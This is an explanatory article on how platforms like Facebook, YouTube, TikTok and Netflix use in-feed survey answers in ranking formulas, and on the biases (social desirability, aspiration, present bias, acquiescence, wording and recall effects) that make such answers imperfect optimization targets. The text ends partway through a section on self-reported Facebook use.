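# How reliable are survey answers as a target for algorithms to optimize?

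## How a survey answer becomes a ranking target

A recommender system is the software that picks and orders what each user of an online platform sees, such as the posts in a social network's feed or the next clip on a video site. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by engagement, which means whether users click, like, share or watch an item. Critics have urged platforms to go by what people say they want, and several now put one-question surveys in the feed and train ranking models on the answers. The answers then become part of an optimization target, the quantity that engineers train or tune an algorithm to maximize. How well survey answers work as a target depends on how well people know and report what they want, who replies, how a model estimates the missing answers, and how video makers respond once a high score is worth money. Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem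 when they train on users' ratings.

### Ranking by predicted actions

A platform may hold billions of items, so it narrows them down in stages. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks a pool of plausible candidates, scores each one, and then adjusts the order a little, for instance to keep one source from filling the screen.

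Surveys mostly enter at the scoring stage. For every candidate, machine-learning models estimate how likely this particular user is to click, like, comment and so on. A formula known as a value model multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the basic form for Instagram's main feed:

score(c) = w₁ × p₁(c) + w₂ × p₂(c) + w₃ × p₃(c) + …

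Here c is a candidate post, each p is the prediction for one kind of action, and each w is the weight on that action. Every time someone requests a feed, Instagram scores a few hundred candidates this way late in the process. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a similar sum, which combines the chance that a member spends more than a set time on a post with the chance that the member likes, comments on or shares it.

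Much of a platform's judgement about what matters is in the weights its ranking algorithm gives to different user actions. Twitter published some of its weights in 2023. Taken at face value, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

Ranking by engagement relies on inferring what people want from what they do. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference, while one that a person reports when asked is a stated preference. Clicks and watch time are proxies, meaning measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters, and the case for surveys began with the ways those proxies failed.

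### Why platforms began to ask

YouTube first relied on clicks to rank videos. But as it explained in a 2021 account of its system, people looking for Wimbledon highlights would click on a video, expecting match footage from its thumbnail, and find someone in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to the ranking, and views immediately dropped by 20%. But watch time included time that people regretted, since they sometimes sit up late watching random videos. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime".

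The date of that last step is slightly uncertain. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) cites a YouTube spokeswoman as saying that the company changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction. A Reuters story that Arab News ran in November 2017 dates the survey-based feature to January 2017.

Facebook started using survey answers earlier. Kacholia (2013) reported in *Showing More High Quality Content* that the company had asked thousands of people whether posts from Pages (the accounts of businesses, publishers and public figures) were timely, trustworthy or "genuinely interesting". Engineers used the answers to build a system that detects high-quality posts, and its output became a factor in the feed score.

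By the end of 2015 Facebook was also showing people two stories and asking which they would rather see. Hoaxes did badly in these comparisons although they drew many comments and reshares, so Facebook began to rank viral posts lower when people said they would rather not see them (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*). Two months later, Zhang and Chen (2016) announced a more general change in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*. The feed would rank stories by how likely a person was to rate them highly and how likely they were to engage with them, because Facebook had found that people reported a better experience when the top stories were likely to get both responses.

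Platforms then began using more survey questions. In 2016 Facebook added a prediction of how informative a person would find a story (*Showing You More Personally Informative Stories*). It combined this with other predictions, such as expected reading time, into one relevancy score, according to the company's description in Nieman Lab (2017). In 2019 Facebook began to favour links that it predicted people would find worth their time, and it soon did the same for photos and videos (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). By 2021 it was testing a question about whether posts were inspirational. Instagram said that year that it surveyed people on whether a short video was entertaining or funny and predicted their answers. TikTok engineers described their survey model in 2024, and engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, described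 theirs in January 2026.

Using survey answers in ranking is now common. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used models that predict survey answers. YouTube's current help page lists satisfaction surveys among the main signals for its recommendations. Platforms still make more use of behavioural data, as Moehring and colleagues note, because it is much cheaper to collect in bulk. In the published cases, platforms use survey answers to correct an engagement score rather than replace it.

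### What the questions ask

An item-level survey is a question about one piece of content. Facebook has asked "Is this post worth your time?" and, in 2016, "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets users answer "uncertain". One YouTube survey had people rate a video from the past week on a scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst".

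These wordings do not measure the same thing. A person may have wanted to see a story and afterwards think it a waste of time. Designers therefore choose the wording that fits what they want to measure. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) preferred to ask Kuaishou viewers about satisfaction because they wanted to measure the immediate experience of the current video rather than longer-term interests or values. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta (2021) instead saw it as an advantage that Facebook's "worth your time" surveys mostly take place outside the immediate reaction to a post.

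A user-level survey is about a person's overall experience or attitude rather than any single item, as in "How was your experience using [platform] today?" or "Would you recommend [platform] to a friend?" The answers are hard to use in a ranking formula because the formula needs a separate number for each candidate, and a bad rating for a whole evening doesn't identify the video at fault. They are better suited to comparing versions of a feed.

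### From the question to the next feed

Facebook Reels, the short-video feed that Meta described in a January 2026 engineering post, illustrates the whole process. Meta asks viewers "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and has them answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Each day the system shows the question in a random share of viewing sessions. Some viewers answer, which gives Meta thousands of responses a day, but this is a small number compared with total views. On Kuaishou, another short-video app, fewer than one view in ten thousand produces an answer.

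Most users have given no survey answer about most videos, so a model has to estimate how they would answer. Meta weights the responses to correct for who saw the question and who chose to reply, reduces the five-point scale to two values, and trains a survey prediction model on the results. The model's inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes, and its output is the probability that a given user would be satisfied with a given video. That probability enters the ranking formula. Videos with high predicted interest get what Meta calls a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down.

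The new selection then affects the next day's surveys, which go out to people watching it. If the model has wrongly marked down a type of video, that type appears less often, so fewer people have the chance to say they liked it.

The feed therefore usually responds to predicted answers rather than actual ones, and these predictions can be inaccurate. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers at around 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

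### The formula with a survey in it

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, write out the final score that TikTok gives a video. In words, it is

final score = sum of (weight × predicted survey answer) + other scores

The sum covers all the survey answers that the model predicts, and "other scores" covers predictions of likes, shares, follows and so on. TikTok's model mainly predicts unfavourable answers, such as "I don't like it" or a report that a video is sexually suggestive. These predictions need a negative weight to lower a video's ranking, while predictions of favourable answers have a positive weight.

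The table compares three invented videos on engagement and on a single survey question, "Was this video worth your time?" The prank clip gets a lot of engagement, but few people would call it worth their time. The reverse is true of the lecture, and the cooking video does fairly well on both. The last four columns show each video's final score and rank as the weight on the survey prediction rises.

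| Video | Other scores | Predicted "yes" | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 (1st) | 1.00 (2nd) | 1.10 (3rd) | 1.30 (3rd) |
| Cooking video | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 (2nd) | 1.05 (1st) | 1.40 (1st) | 2.10 (2nd) |
| Lecture | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.85 (3rd) | 1.30 (2nd) | 2.20 (1st) |

The survey answers are the same in every column, and only the weight given to them changes. The cooking video overtakes the prank clip once the weight passes 0.4, and the lecture reaches the top only above 1.5. A platform can truthfully say that it ranks by what users say even if the weight is so small that it hardly changes the order. Companies seldom publish these weights, and *Better Feeds* recommends that regulators require them to.

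### Four jobs for the same answer

Someone has to decide how large the weight should be, usually based on some other measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to "maximize" something, and a survey can be used at any of them.

The top level is a goal for a team or the whole company, such as YouTube's "quality watch time". People familiar with the plans told Bergen and Shaw in 2019 that this measure influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to video makers, although the company had not yet settled how to calculate it.

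At the level below that, platforms compare ordinary users over six to twelve months with a holdout group, who are exempt from a set of changes. Facebook ran such a comparison in 2018, after rebuilding its ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher under the new ranking. A related survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

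Launch tests are shorter, typically a week or two, and help a team decide whether to release a change. TikTok uses its "survey like rate", the share of submitted answers that say "like", in these tests. Broad questions tend to fail because a single change seldom shifts the answers by a detectable amount. One internal Facebook document described the company's sentiment measures as "often too noisy" to guide everyday decisions.

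The lowest level is the ranking formula itself, where the predicted answer is one term among many.

A platform can include survey answers in its ranking formula while tuning the formula to improve something else. Often that is retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, which platforms track through daily or monthly active users and the number of sessions. Instagram tunes its weights through automated experiments against a few headline metrics, and Chen and colleagues call sessions and daily active users the core measures of visits and retention. Meta reports that every use of the Reels survey model improved its top-level retention metrics. When retention is the goal, the weight given to survey answers depends on how well they help bring users back. If a more honest question brought back fewer users, the tuning would presumably favour the less honest one.

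### Why errors grow when an algorithm optimizes

The top three levels use averages over many people, in which much of the error in individual answers cancels out. Ranking is more sensitive to error because it picks out extreme scores.

Suppose that a hundred candidate videos each have a true 50% chance of a "worth my time" answer, and that the model's estimate for each is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of the hundred estimates will usually be within a point or two of the truth, which is accurate enough for a report to management. But the feed puts the video with the highest estimate first, and that estimate will be about 75% on average. The video's true chance is still 50%. The estimate is too high because ranking selects the video whose chance the model overestimated most. Launch tests have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues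 point out that measured effects at launch run too high because teams release the changes that happened to look best.

Survey error that affects one kind of video does more lasting damage than random error, which favours no particular kind. Suppose people overstate how worthwhile they find lectures by 20 points, and lectures make up 5% of views. The platform-wide average is then only one point too high, but the ranking formula raises every lecture's score by 20 points multiplied by the survey weight. In the table above, at a weight of 2, an overstatement of 5 points would account for the lecture's entire lead over the cooking video. If lectures then grow to 30% of views, the error in the average grows from one point to six, so measured satisfaction rises partly because the feed shows more of the content that people overrate.

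Conversely, if everyone adds the same 10 points to every answer, the average is badly wrong but the ranking does not change. A survey that passes its checks as a measuring instrument may therefore still fail as a ranking target. The errors that matter most for ranking are those that differ between videos or between users.

Ranking videos by survey answers can spread false claims even when the answers are accurate. YouTube executives conceded in 2017 that if a viewer rates a video calling the moon landing a hoax as one of the best of the week, the system recommends that video and similar ones more widely. "People will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things," Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering there, told Reuters. By 2021, YouTube was using separate models, trained on the judgements of human evaluators, to demote such videos even when viewers said they were satisfied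 with them.

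## Answers that describe who people want to be or to appear to be

Suppose a video app shows someone a lecture on the First World War and then asks whether it was worth their time. The viewer skipped through most of it but taps "yes".

The viewer may have found the lecture dull and said otherwise to make a good impression, which psychologists call impression management. Or they may sincerely but wrongly believe that they enjoy lectures, which is self-deception. Both are forms of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make respondents look good to others or to themselves. But the viewer may also know that they prefer prank clips in the evening and wish they didn't. In that case "yes" is an aspirational answer, a sincere report of what a person wishes they wanted or did.

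The ranking model receives the same "yes" whether a viewer is trying to make a good impression, sincerely believes something false, or is describing an aspiration, though the remedies differ. A promise of privacy should reduce impression management but won't correct a sincere false belief. An aspirational answer may not need correcting, depending on what the platform is trying to find out.

### What the scales can detect

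In 1953 the psychologist Allen Edwards had one group of college students rate how desirable various personality traits were, and asked a second group which of the traits they had. The two groups' answers matched so closely that Edwards could hardly tell whether the self-descriptions measured personality or just which traits students admired.

Edwards later built a 39-item scale for this tendency, but scores on it correlated highly with a measure of hopelessness. A low score could mean that someone was frank or that they were unhappy. Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe tried to avoid this problem in 1960 by asking about everyday behavior that people approve of but rarely manage. The Marlowe-Crowne scale has 33 true-or-false statements, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". Someone who claims many such virtues is probably exaggerating.

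Some people are unusually kind and honest, and people who score high on social desirability scales also tend to be more agreeable and conscientious. A researcher who discards the high scorers may therefore exclude people who answered honestly along with those who lied. Some personality tests also became much less predictive after researchers corrected for social desirability, which suggests that the correction removed real differences between people.

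A single score also doesn't show whether respondents are deceiving themselves or other people. Statistical reviews had found that the existing scales fell into two clusters, and in the 1980s Delroy Paulhus proposed that one cluster measured self-deception and the other impression management. If he is right, impression management should rise when respondents think that others will see their answers, while self-deception should stay much the same.

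Paulhus's questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has 20 items for each component. The self-deception items cover things like overconfidence in one's memory and claims to know about things that don't exist. Respondents answer on a seven-point scale and only extreme answers earn a point, so each component is scored from 0 to 20. When people retook the inventory five weeks later, their new scores correlated with their first ones at between 0.65 and 0.69, so the scores are stable enough for comparing groups but rough for judging one person.

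Neither questionnaire would help a recommender system much. Both measure a person's general tendency, so their scores can't show whether a user inflates answers about lectures more than answers about cooking videos. They also don't cover what people wish they wanted, so researchers can't use them to identify aspirational answers.

### Films for next week and films for tonight

Film choices give better evidence on aspiration, since most people can name a few films they feel they ought to see. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people make real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films. People who picked several films at once, most of them for later viewing, chose more highbrow films than people who picked one at a time. Similarly, people who picked several lottery tickets at once chose more tickets for a later prize draw and fewer instant-win tickets.

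The usual explanation is present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Laibson (2014), in *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, uses a standard model of it:

value today = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit or cost felt now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are those felt later. The factor δ is ordinary patience, and β, when it is below 1, marks down everything in the future by the same proportion. Laibson sets β to ½ and δ to 1 and considers a foreign film that takes 2 units more effort to watch than a fun one but brings 3 units more benefit afterwards:

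- Choosing for next week: ½ × (3 − 2) = +0.5, so the person picks the foreign film.
- Choosing for tonight: −2 + ½ × 3 = −0.5, so the person picks the fun one.

The person has not lied, and the film's costs and benefits are the same in both lines. A question about what someone wants in their feed in general prompts the calculation for next week, while a video that plays automatically prompts the one for tonight. Laibson points out in his slides that nobody announces a plan to watch more television next year, and he asks what self-reports reflect, even if they are trustworthy.

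Films fit the model imperfectly. In *More on Netflix*, Farrell (2004) published an email from a reader, Hunt Stilwell, who accepted the pattern but saw little difference between the downsides of the two types of film. Overeating has consequences that watching a silly comedy does not. A desire for variety could also explain the pattern. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) found that people who choose several items together pick more variety than people who choose them separately. A comedy fan who has to name three films may include *Schindler's List* to avoid listing three comedies. The 1999 experiments found evidence of both effects, so some of the extra highbrow choices may have had little to do with self-improvement.

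Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among paying customers. They obtained four months of records from 2006, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals, from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, kept up to three discs for as long as they liked, and maintained a ranked queue of films to receive next. They were therefore choosing films for later when they ranked the queue, and for immediate viewing when they picked from the discs at home.

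To sort the films, the researchers had 145 American volunteers rate a selection of them from 1 to 7 as "should" films, which offer long-term value, and again as "want" films, which offer short-term value. They subtracted the second rating from the first, then used genre, age and other features to estimate a score for all 17,258 titles in the catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning documentary from 1942, was at the "should" end, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, was at the "want" end.

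Customers kept "should" films longer. They kept a film 2% longer when its score was one standard deviation higher, and the researchers estimated that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. The researchers also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented consecutively. Customers returned the two films in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film sent was more of a "should" film than the second, compared with 11.3% when it was less of one.

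These differences are small. Among customers with enough rentals to analyse separately, about 55% tended to keep "should" films longer, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because in many pairs the customer had probably watched the first film before the second arrived. The gap also shrank as customers gained experience with the service. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn about their own present bias, since experience should make no difference if there were a good reason to keep "should" films longer.

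In this study, the queue was a slightly biased guide to what people watched. But a queued film would later take up one of three places, whereas tapping "worth my time" doesn't commit people to anything, so survey answers could easily be further from behaviour than these queues were.

### Why Netflix gave up its stars

Netflix concluded from its own data that it should give ratings less weight. In 2017 it replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. By then it had collected more than 10 billion star ratings, but Todd Yellin, its vice president of product, told journalists that behaviour was the more important signal. Variety reported that users would give documentaries five stars and silly movies three, but watch the silly movies more often. Yellin's colleague Xavier Amatriain had earlier called many of the ratings aspirational.

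Netflix's public announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, gave a different reason, which was that many members did not understand what the stars were for. A star rating on a shopping or review site goes into an average that other people read, but on Netflix it helped choose the member's own recommendations. Digital Trends noted that members also mistook the stars Netflix showed them, which were personalized predictions, for ratings by critics or other viewers. In tests, thumbs brought in three times as many ratings as stars.

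If people thought they were writing reviews, aspiration isn't needed to explain why they rated documentaries highly. A member who gives a documentary five stars and a comedy three may be accurately reporting which film is better. One reader commented on Variety's article that they would play "fluff tv" on repeat in the background but watch something good only once, with full attention. Another Netflix employee, Carlos Gomez-Uribe, similarly said that people rate *Schindler's List* highly but may not want to watch it on a Wednesday night after a long day at work.

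So Netflix had good evidence that star ratings were a poor guide to what it wanted to predict, which was what people would watch next. It had much weaker evidence that people were wrong about what they valued. The change to thumbs doesn't settle whether they were, because people can also give an aspirational thumbs-up, and getting three times as many answers doesn't make each one more accurate.

### Choosing a feed for somebody else

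Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia studied the same kind of gap with social media posts in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026). Their participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The posts came from sources ranging from fact-checkers to conspiracy pages. Each participant then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

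Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. One participant described liking a conspiracy post once and then getting many similar posts they didn't want.

The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded anyone who showed no gap because they wanted to interview people who did. The recruitment figures imply that 34 of 38 otherwise eligible respondents had a gap, but the test was lenient. Respondents counted as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality type of post in the mock feed and then gave that type one coin or none. An even split would put 1.25 coins on each post, so giving one coin is weak evidence that someone wants to avoid it. The two tasks also differed in more than the question they posed, since participants scrolled the feed against a timer and the researchers told them to react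 instinctively.

In the interviews that followed, each participant picked one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), said what values should guide that person's feed, and then ranked or threw out 15 posts. Kim and colleagues used invented people so that participants would feel less pressure to look good than if they were judging their own feeds and habits. The researchers also wanted to hear what participants thought a feed ought to do, rather than what they personally liked.

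Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a value, and five mentioned entertainment. The feeds participants built were less similar to a ranking of the same posts by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were. Most participants found their own version more satisfying.

Using a persona probably does reduce embarrassment, but it also changes the question. Many people would serve a guest a healthier dinner than they cook for themselves, and asking someone what a young conservative ought to read doesn't measure what they want to read themselves. Participants also still had an audience, because they explained their choices aloud to a researcher in an hour-long video call. Nobody then used the feed they had built, so they were satisfied with the plan for a feed rather than the experience of using it.

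Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, taking the point of view of a company that wants people to stay on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. These two were presumably sincere about their values, but a model trained on their choices of individual posts would have learned values opposite to the ones they stated.

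### What people say they would pay

The coins in that experiment were imaginary, and people often say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is real. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had used the same method to elicit both hypothetical and actual payments. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35. At that ratio, someone who says they would pay $13.50 actually pays $10.

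That is a smaller gap than the factor of two or three that economists had often assumed. But the ratios were heavily skewed, with some hypothetical amounts many times larger than the real ones. This spread matters more for a ranking than the median does, because the harm comes from overstating the value of some videos more than others.

There was also some evidence that people overstate less when they choose between options than when they name a value for one. A platform could therefore ask which of two videos someone would rather have in the feed, as Facebook did in 2015. Picking a lecture over a comedy then means giving up the comedy, at least in the survey, though the viewer can still pick the lecture and watch the comedy afterwards.

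### Why the standard remedies rarely fit a feed

Survey researchers have many ways to get more honest answers, and the simplest is anonymity. People admit to more embarrassing things when they fill in a form themselves and nobody can link it to them. Promises of confidentiality work less reliably, because they reassure some respondents and make others suspicious. In-feed surveys already have the advantage that no interviewer is present. But anonymous answers would be useless for personal ranking, because the survey prediction model has to connect each answer to a user and a video.

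Researchers can also ask about other people. In the nominative technique, they ask respondents how many of their close friends have done something, and use the answers to estimate how common it is in the population. This gives no information about a respondent's own taste.

A list experiment hides each person's answer to a sensitive question by asking only how many statements on a list they agree with. Suppose people in one random group see four harmless statements and agree with 2.1 of them on average. People in a second random group see the same four plus "I enjoyed a video of a street fight this week" and agree with 2.4 on average. The difference of 0.3 means that about 30% agreed with the added statement.

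This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of one in the number of statements they report, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if all 2,000 people were asked directly. The extra noise may not be worth it, because the bias is often modest. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared list experiments with direct questions across many studies and found that the bias was typically below 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects.

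In the randomized response technique, respondents secretly toss a coin, say "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 65% say "yes", about 50 of those points come from people who tossed heads, and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 30%. The technique can do worse than a direct question. When researchers checked several methods against people's observed illegal use of natural resources, randomized response performed poorly and a secret ballot box was by far the most accurate.

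In the bogus pipeline method, researchers falsely convince respondents that a machine like a lie detector will reveal their true attitudes, so pretending seems pointless. Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed twenty years of such experiments in 1993 and concluded that the method worked, although researchers had largely stopped using it. A platform could do without the fake machine by truthfully telling users that it will compare their answers with their viewing history. But this would probably push users to give answers that match their viewing history, when the platform already has that history and is asking to learn where the two differ.

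The group methods could still help with calibration. A platform could run a list experiment on a few thousand people to estimate how far a direct question overstates enjoyment of lectures, and then adjust its predictions for lectures as a whole. This would correct for some of the impression management but not for aspirational answers, because people who sincerely wish to watch more lectures would give the same answer even if nobody could trace it to them.

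### Is an aspirational answer an error?

An aspirational "yes" to "Will you watch this lecture tonight?" is a bad forecast, but the same answer to "Do you want more lectures in your feed?" may be true. Read and colleagues end by asking whether choices made in advance or one at a time come closer to what people "really" want, but their experiments can't show which.

The best argument for taking aspirations seriously is that people act on them when they can. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, some of whom received a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet over 12 weeks the tool reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%, or 22 minutes a day. The paper estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. If that is roughly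 right, behaviour is itself a biased measure of what people want, and a platform that treats every minute of viewing as a preference is learning partly from lapses in self-control.

People sometimes regret the tempting choice, too. A commenter on Farrell's post still regretted the many tired evenings when they chose gory trash over an old foreign film.

This argument is limited because the experiment concerned how long people spend on their phones, and wanting to watch for less time is different from wanting better videos. Laibson also observes that people rarely seek out commitment for its own sake. Most of the commitments they do make come with something else, such as a mortgage. A wish is a weak reason to rearrange someone's feed if they would never accept any inconvenience to fulfill it.

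The other side can point to people who left after getting what they had asked for. Stilwell gave up Netflix's DVD service after filling the queue with worthy films, and a commenter on Farrell's post quit over "the inevitable virtue build-up". But another subscriber reported watching "way, way more" classics and foreign films than before, and managing the queue so that no more than one of them was at home at a time. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment on a blog, but they suggest that the same tool can help one person live up to an aspiration and mainly make another feel guilty.

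People may find it harder to live up to their aspirations with a feed than with a DVD queue. Experiments on repeated choices have found that people indulge more when they expect to face a similar choice later. In a feed, the next choice is always one swipe away, so people can always plan to watch a lecture later.

Even a wholly sincere aspiration is worth little to someone who scrolls past the video. In the earlier example with three invented videos, 90% of people were predicted to call the lecture worth their time, against 70% for the cooking video and 20% for the prank clip. Suppose that those figures hold for people who watch, and that one person in ten watches the lecture when it appears, six in ten watch the cooking video and nine in ten watch the prank. Every 100 showings then produce these results:

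| Video | Viewings | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile minus not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 90 | 18 | 72 | −54 |
| Cooking video | 60 | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| Lecture | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The cooking video scores highest whether or not the platform subtracts the viewings that people did not find worthwhile. The prank clip scores higher than the lecture if the platform counts only worthwhile viewings, but far lower if it subtracts the others. A platform can estimate every number in the table from surveys and viewing data, but it still has to decide how much to subtract for a viewing that was not worthwhile.

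## How wording, memory and chance change the answer

In that example, the lecture's 90% predicts how viewers would answer one question, "Was this video worth your time?" If the platform asked whether they enjoyed the video, or whether it was good for the world, the percentages would change and the three videos might rank in a different order. Some viewers would also answer the same question differently next week. A viewer's answer therefore depends on how the question is worded and when it is asked, as well as on their opinion of the video.

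### Asking about "you" or about "people"

Several participants in a workshop summarized by Cunningham and colleagues had often seen answers change significantly when a survey asked users whether a post would make people angry instead of whether it made them angry. Asking "Is this post good for the world?" also gave different results from asking users whether they liked it.

People can reasonably give different answers to the two questions in each pair. Someone may enjoy watching a politician's humiliation and still think the world would be better without the clip. But the answers can also differ because of embarrassment, since it is easier to say that a post would make "people" angry than to admit to being angry.

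A platform can't tell from the answers alone which of these explanations is right. If 20% of users say a post angers them and 50% say it would anger people, many users may be angry but unwilling to admit it, or users may overestimate how easily others get angry.

The better wording depends on what the platform is deciding. It needs a person's reaction to order that person's feed, but may learn more from opinions about what is good for the world when deciding which posts to show everyone less often. Companies can also choose a wording because its answers support a change they already want to make.

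### Too many fours and fives

Workshop participants said that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. They said this is partly because "worth your time" is a low bar, so people who found a video mildly pleasant and people who loved it both give it a high score. Viewers have also usually chosen to keep watching the video, which removes many of those who would have given it a 1.

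The pile-up of high answers matters because some platforms reduce the scale to two values, as Meta does for Reels. Suppose 50% of viewers answer 5, 45% answer 4 and 5% answer anything lower. If the platform counts both 4 and 5 as "satisfied", 95% of answers are positive and the model has few negative examples to learn from. If it counts only 5, the answers split evenly, and each one carries more than three times as much information, measured by Shannon entropy. Similarly, if nearly all of YouTube's star ratings were fours and fives, its "valued watchtime" would hardly differ from ordinary watch time.

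YouTube tried to spread out the favourable answers in one survey by offering the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are favourable, so a viewer who liked a video has to say how much. But a viewer who was slightly bored and one who was disgusted both have to choose "not good". This scale suits a platform that wants to find its best videos, but it would suit TikTok's survey model less well, since that model mainly predicts unfavourable answers.

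### Saying yes when in doubt

Many in-feed questions can be answered with yes or no, and people tend to say yes, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Hill and Roberts measured it in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* by randomly giving people one of two opposite versions of the same question, so that a "yes" to one meant the same as a "no" to the other. The two versions would give the same estimate if people answered only according to their beliefs, but acquiescence inflated the estimated share of people holding some false beliefs by up to 50%, in both the United States and China. With 50% inflation, a belief held by 20% of people would appear to be held by 30%.

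Politeness explains only part of this. A follow-up, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, traced one relationship in the original results to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and found that attention checks did not fully solve the problem. The distinction hardly matters for a ranking model, because a "yes" is weak evidence about the video whether the respondent didn't read the question or is just agreeable.

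If acquiescence raised every video's score equally, it wouldn't change the ranking. But people probably agree by default more often when they have no strong opinion, and some videos leave more people without one. Imagine two videos:

| Video | Liked it | Disliked it | No real opinion | "Yes" if the undecided split evenly | "Yes" if the undecided all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-up comedy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 65% | 70% |
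| Train journey | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The comedy wins if undecided viewers split evenly, but the train journey wins if they all agree. A platform can reduce this problem by offering an "uncertain" option, as Kuaishou does. It can also name both sides in the question, for instance by asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time or a waste of it.

### What came just before the question

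Earlier questions can change later answers too. Gallup, the American polling company, asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. In early 2009 its analysts noticed lower scores among people who had first answered questions about politics. Gallup tested this by leaving out the political questions for some respondents at random, and found that including those questions lowered the average score by 0.67 of a rung, about as much as the financial crisis did. It largely removed the problem by asking people, before the ladder question, whether they were satisfied with their personal life, which turned their attention back to themselves.

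Question order doesn't always affect answers. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) varied the order of two questions about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe for 874 members of a German online panel, and found no effect on the answers. Designers therefore have to test for order effects in their own surveys.

If an upsetting news clip in a feed lowers the rating of whatever follows it, people who watch a lot of news will give lower ratings to everything else, including cooking videos. A model could then learn that news watchers dislike cooking videos, when the clips had only put them in a bad mood. Showing surveys at random moments makes the effect easier to detect, because the platform can compare ratings of the same video after different posts, but it doesn't remove the effect from individual answers.

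### What people remember about their own use

Some surveys also require people to remember what they did. *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2020) compared what 49,934 people in 15 countries reported about their Facebook use with the company's server logs. Two of the researchers worked at Facebook. Each person answered one of ten questions, and the table shows the results for four of them. The last column gives the correlation between reported and logged use.

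| Question | Too low | Correct | Too high | Correlation with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per day, typed in | 11% | 0% | 89% | 0.29 |
| Minutes per day, typed in | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.25 |
| Time per day, choice of six ranges | 34% | 27% | 39% | 0.40 |
| Visits per day, choice of five ranges | 49% | 34% | 18% | 0.42 |

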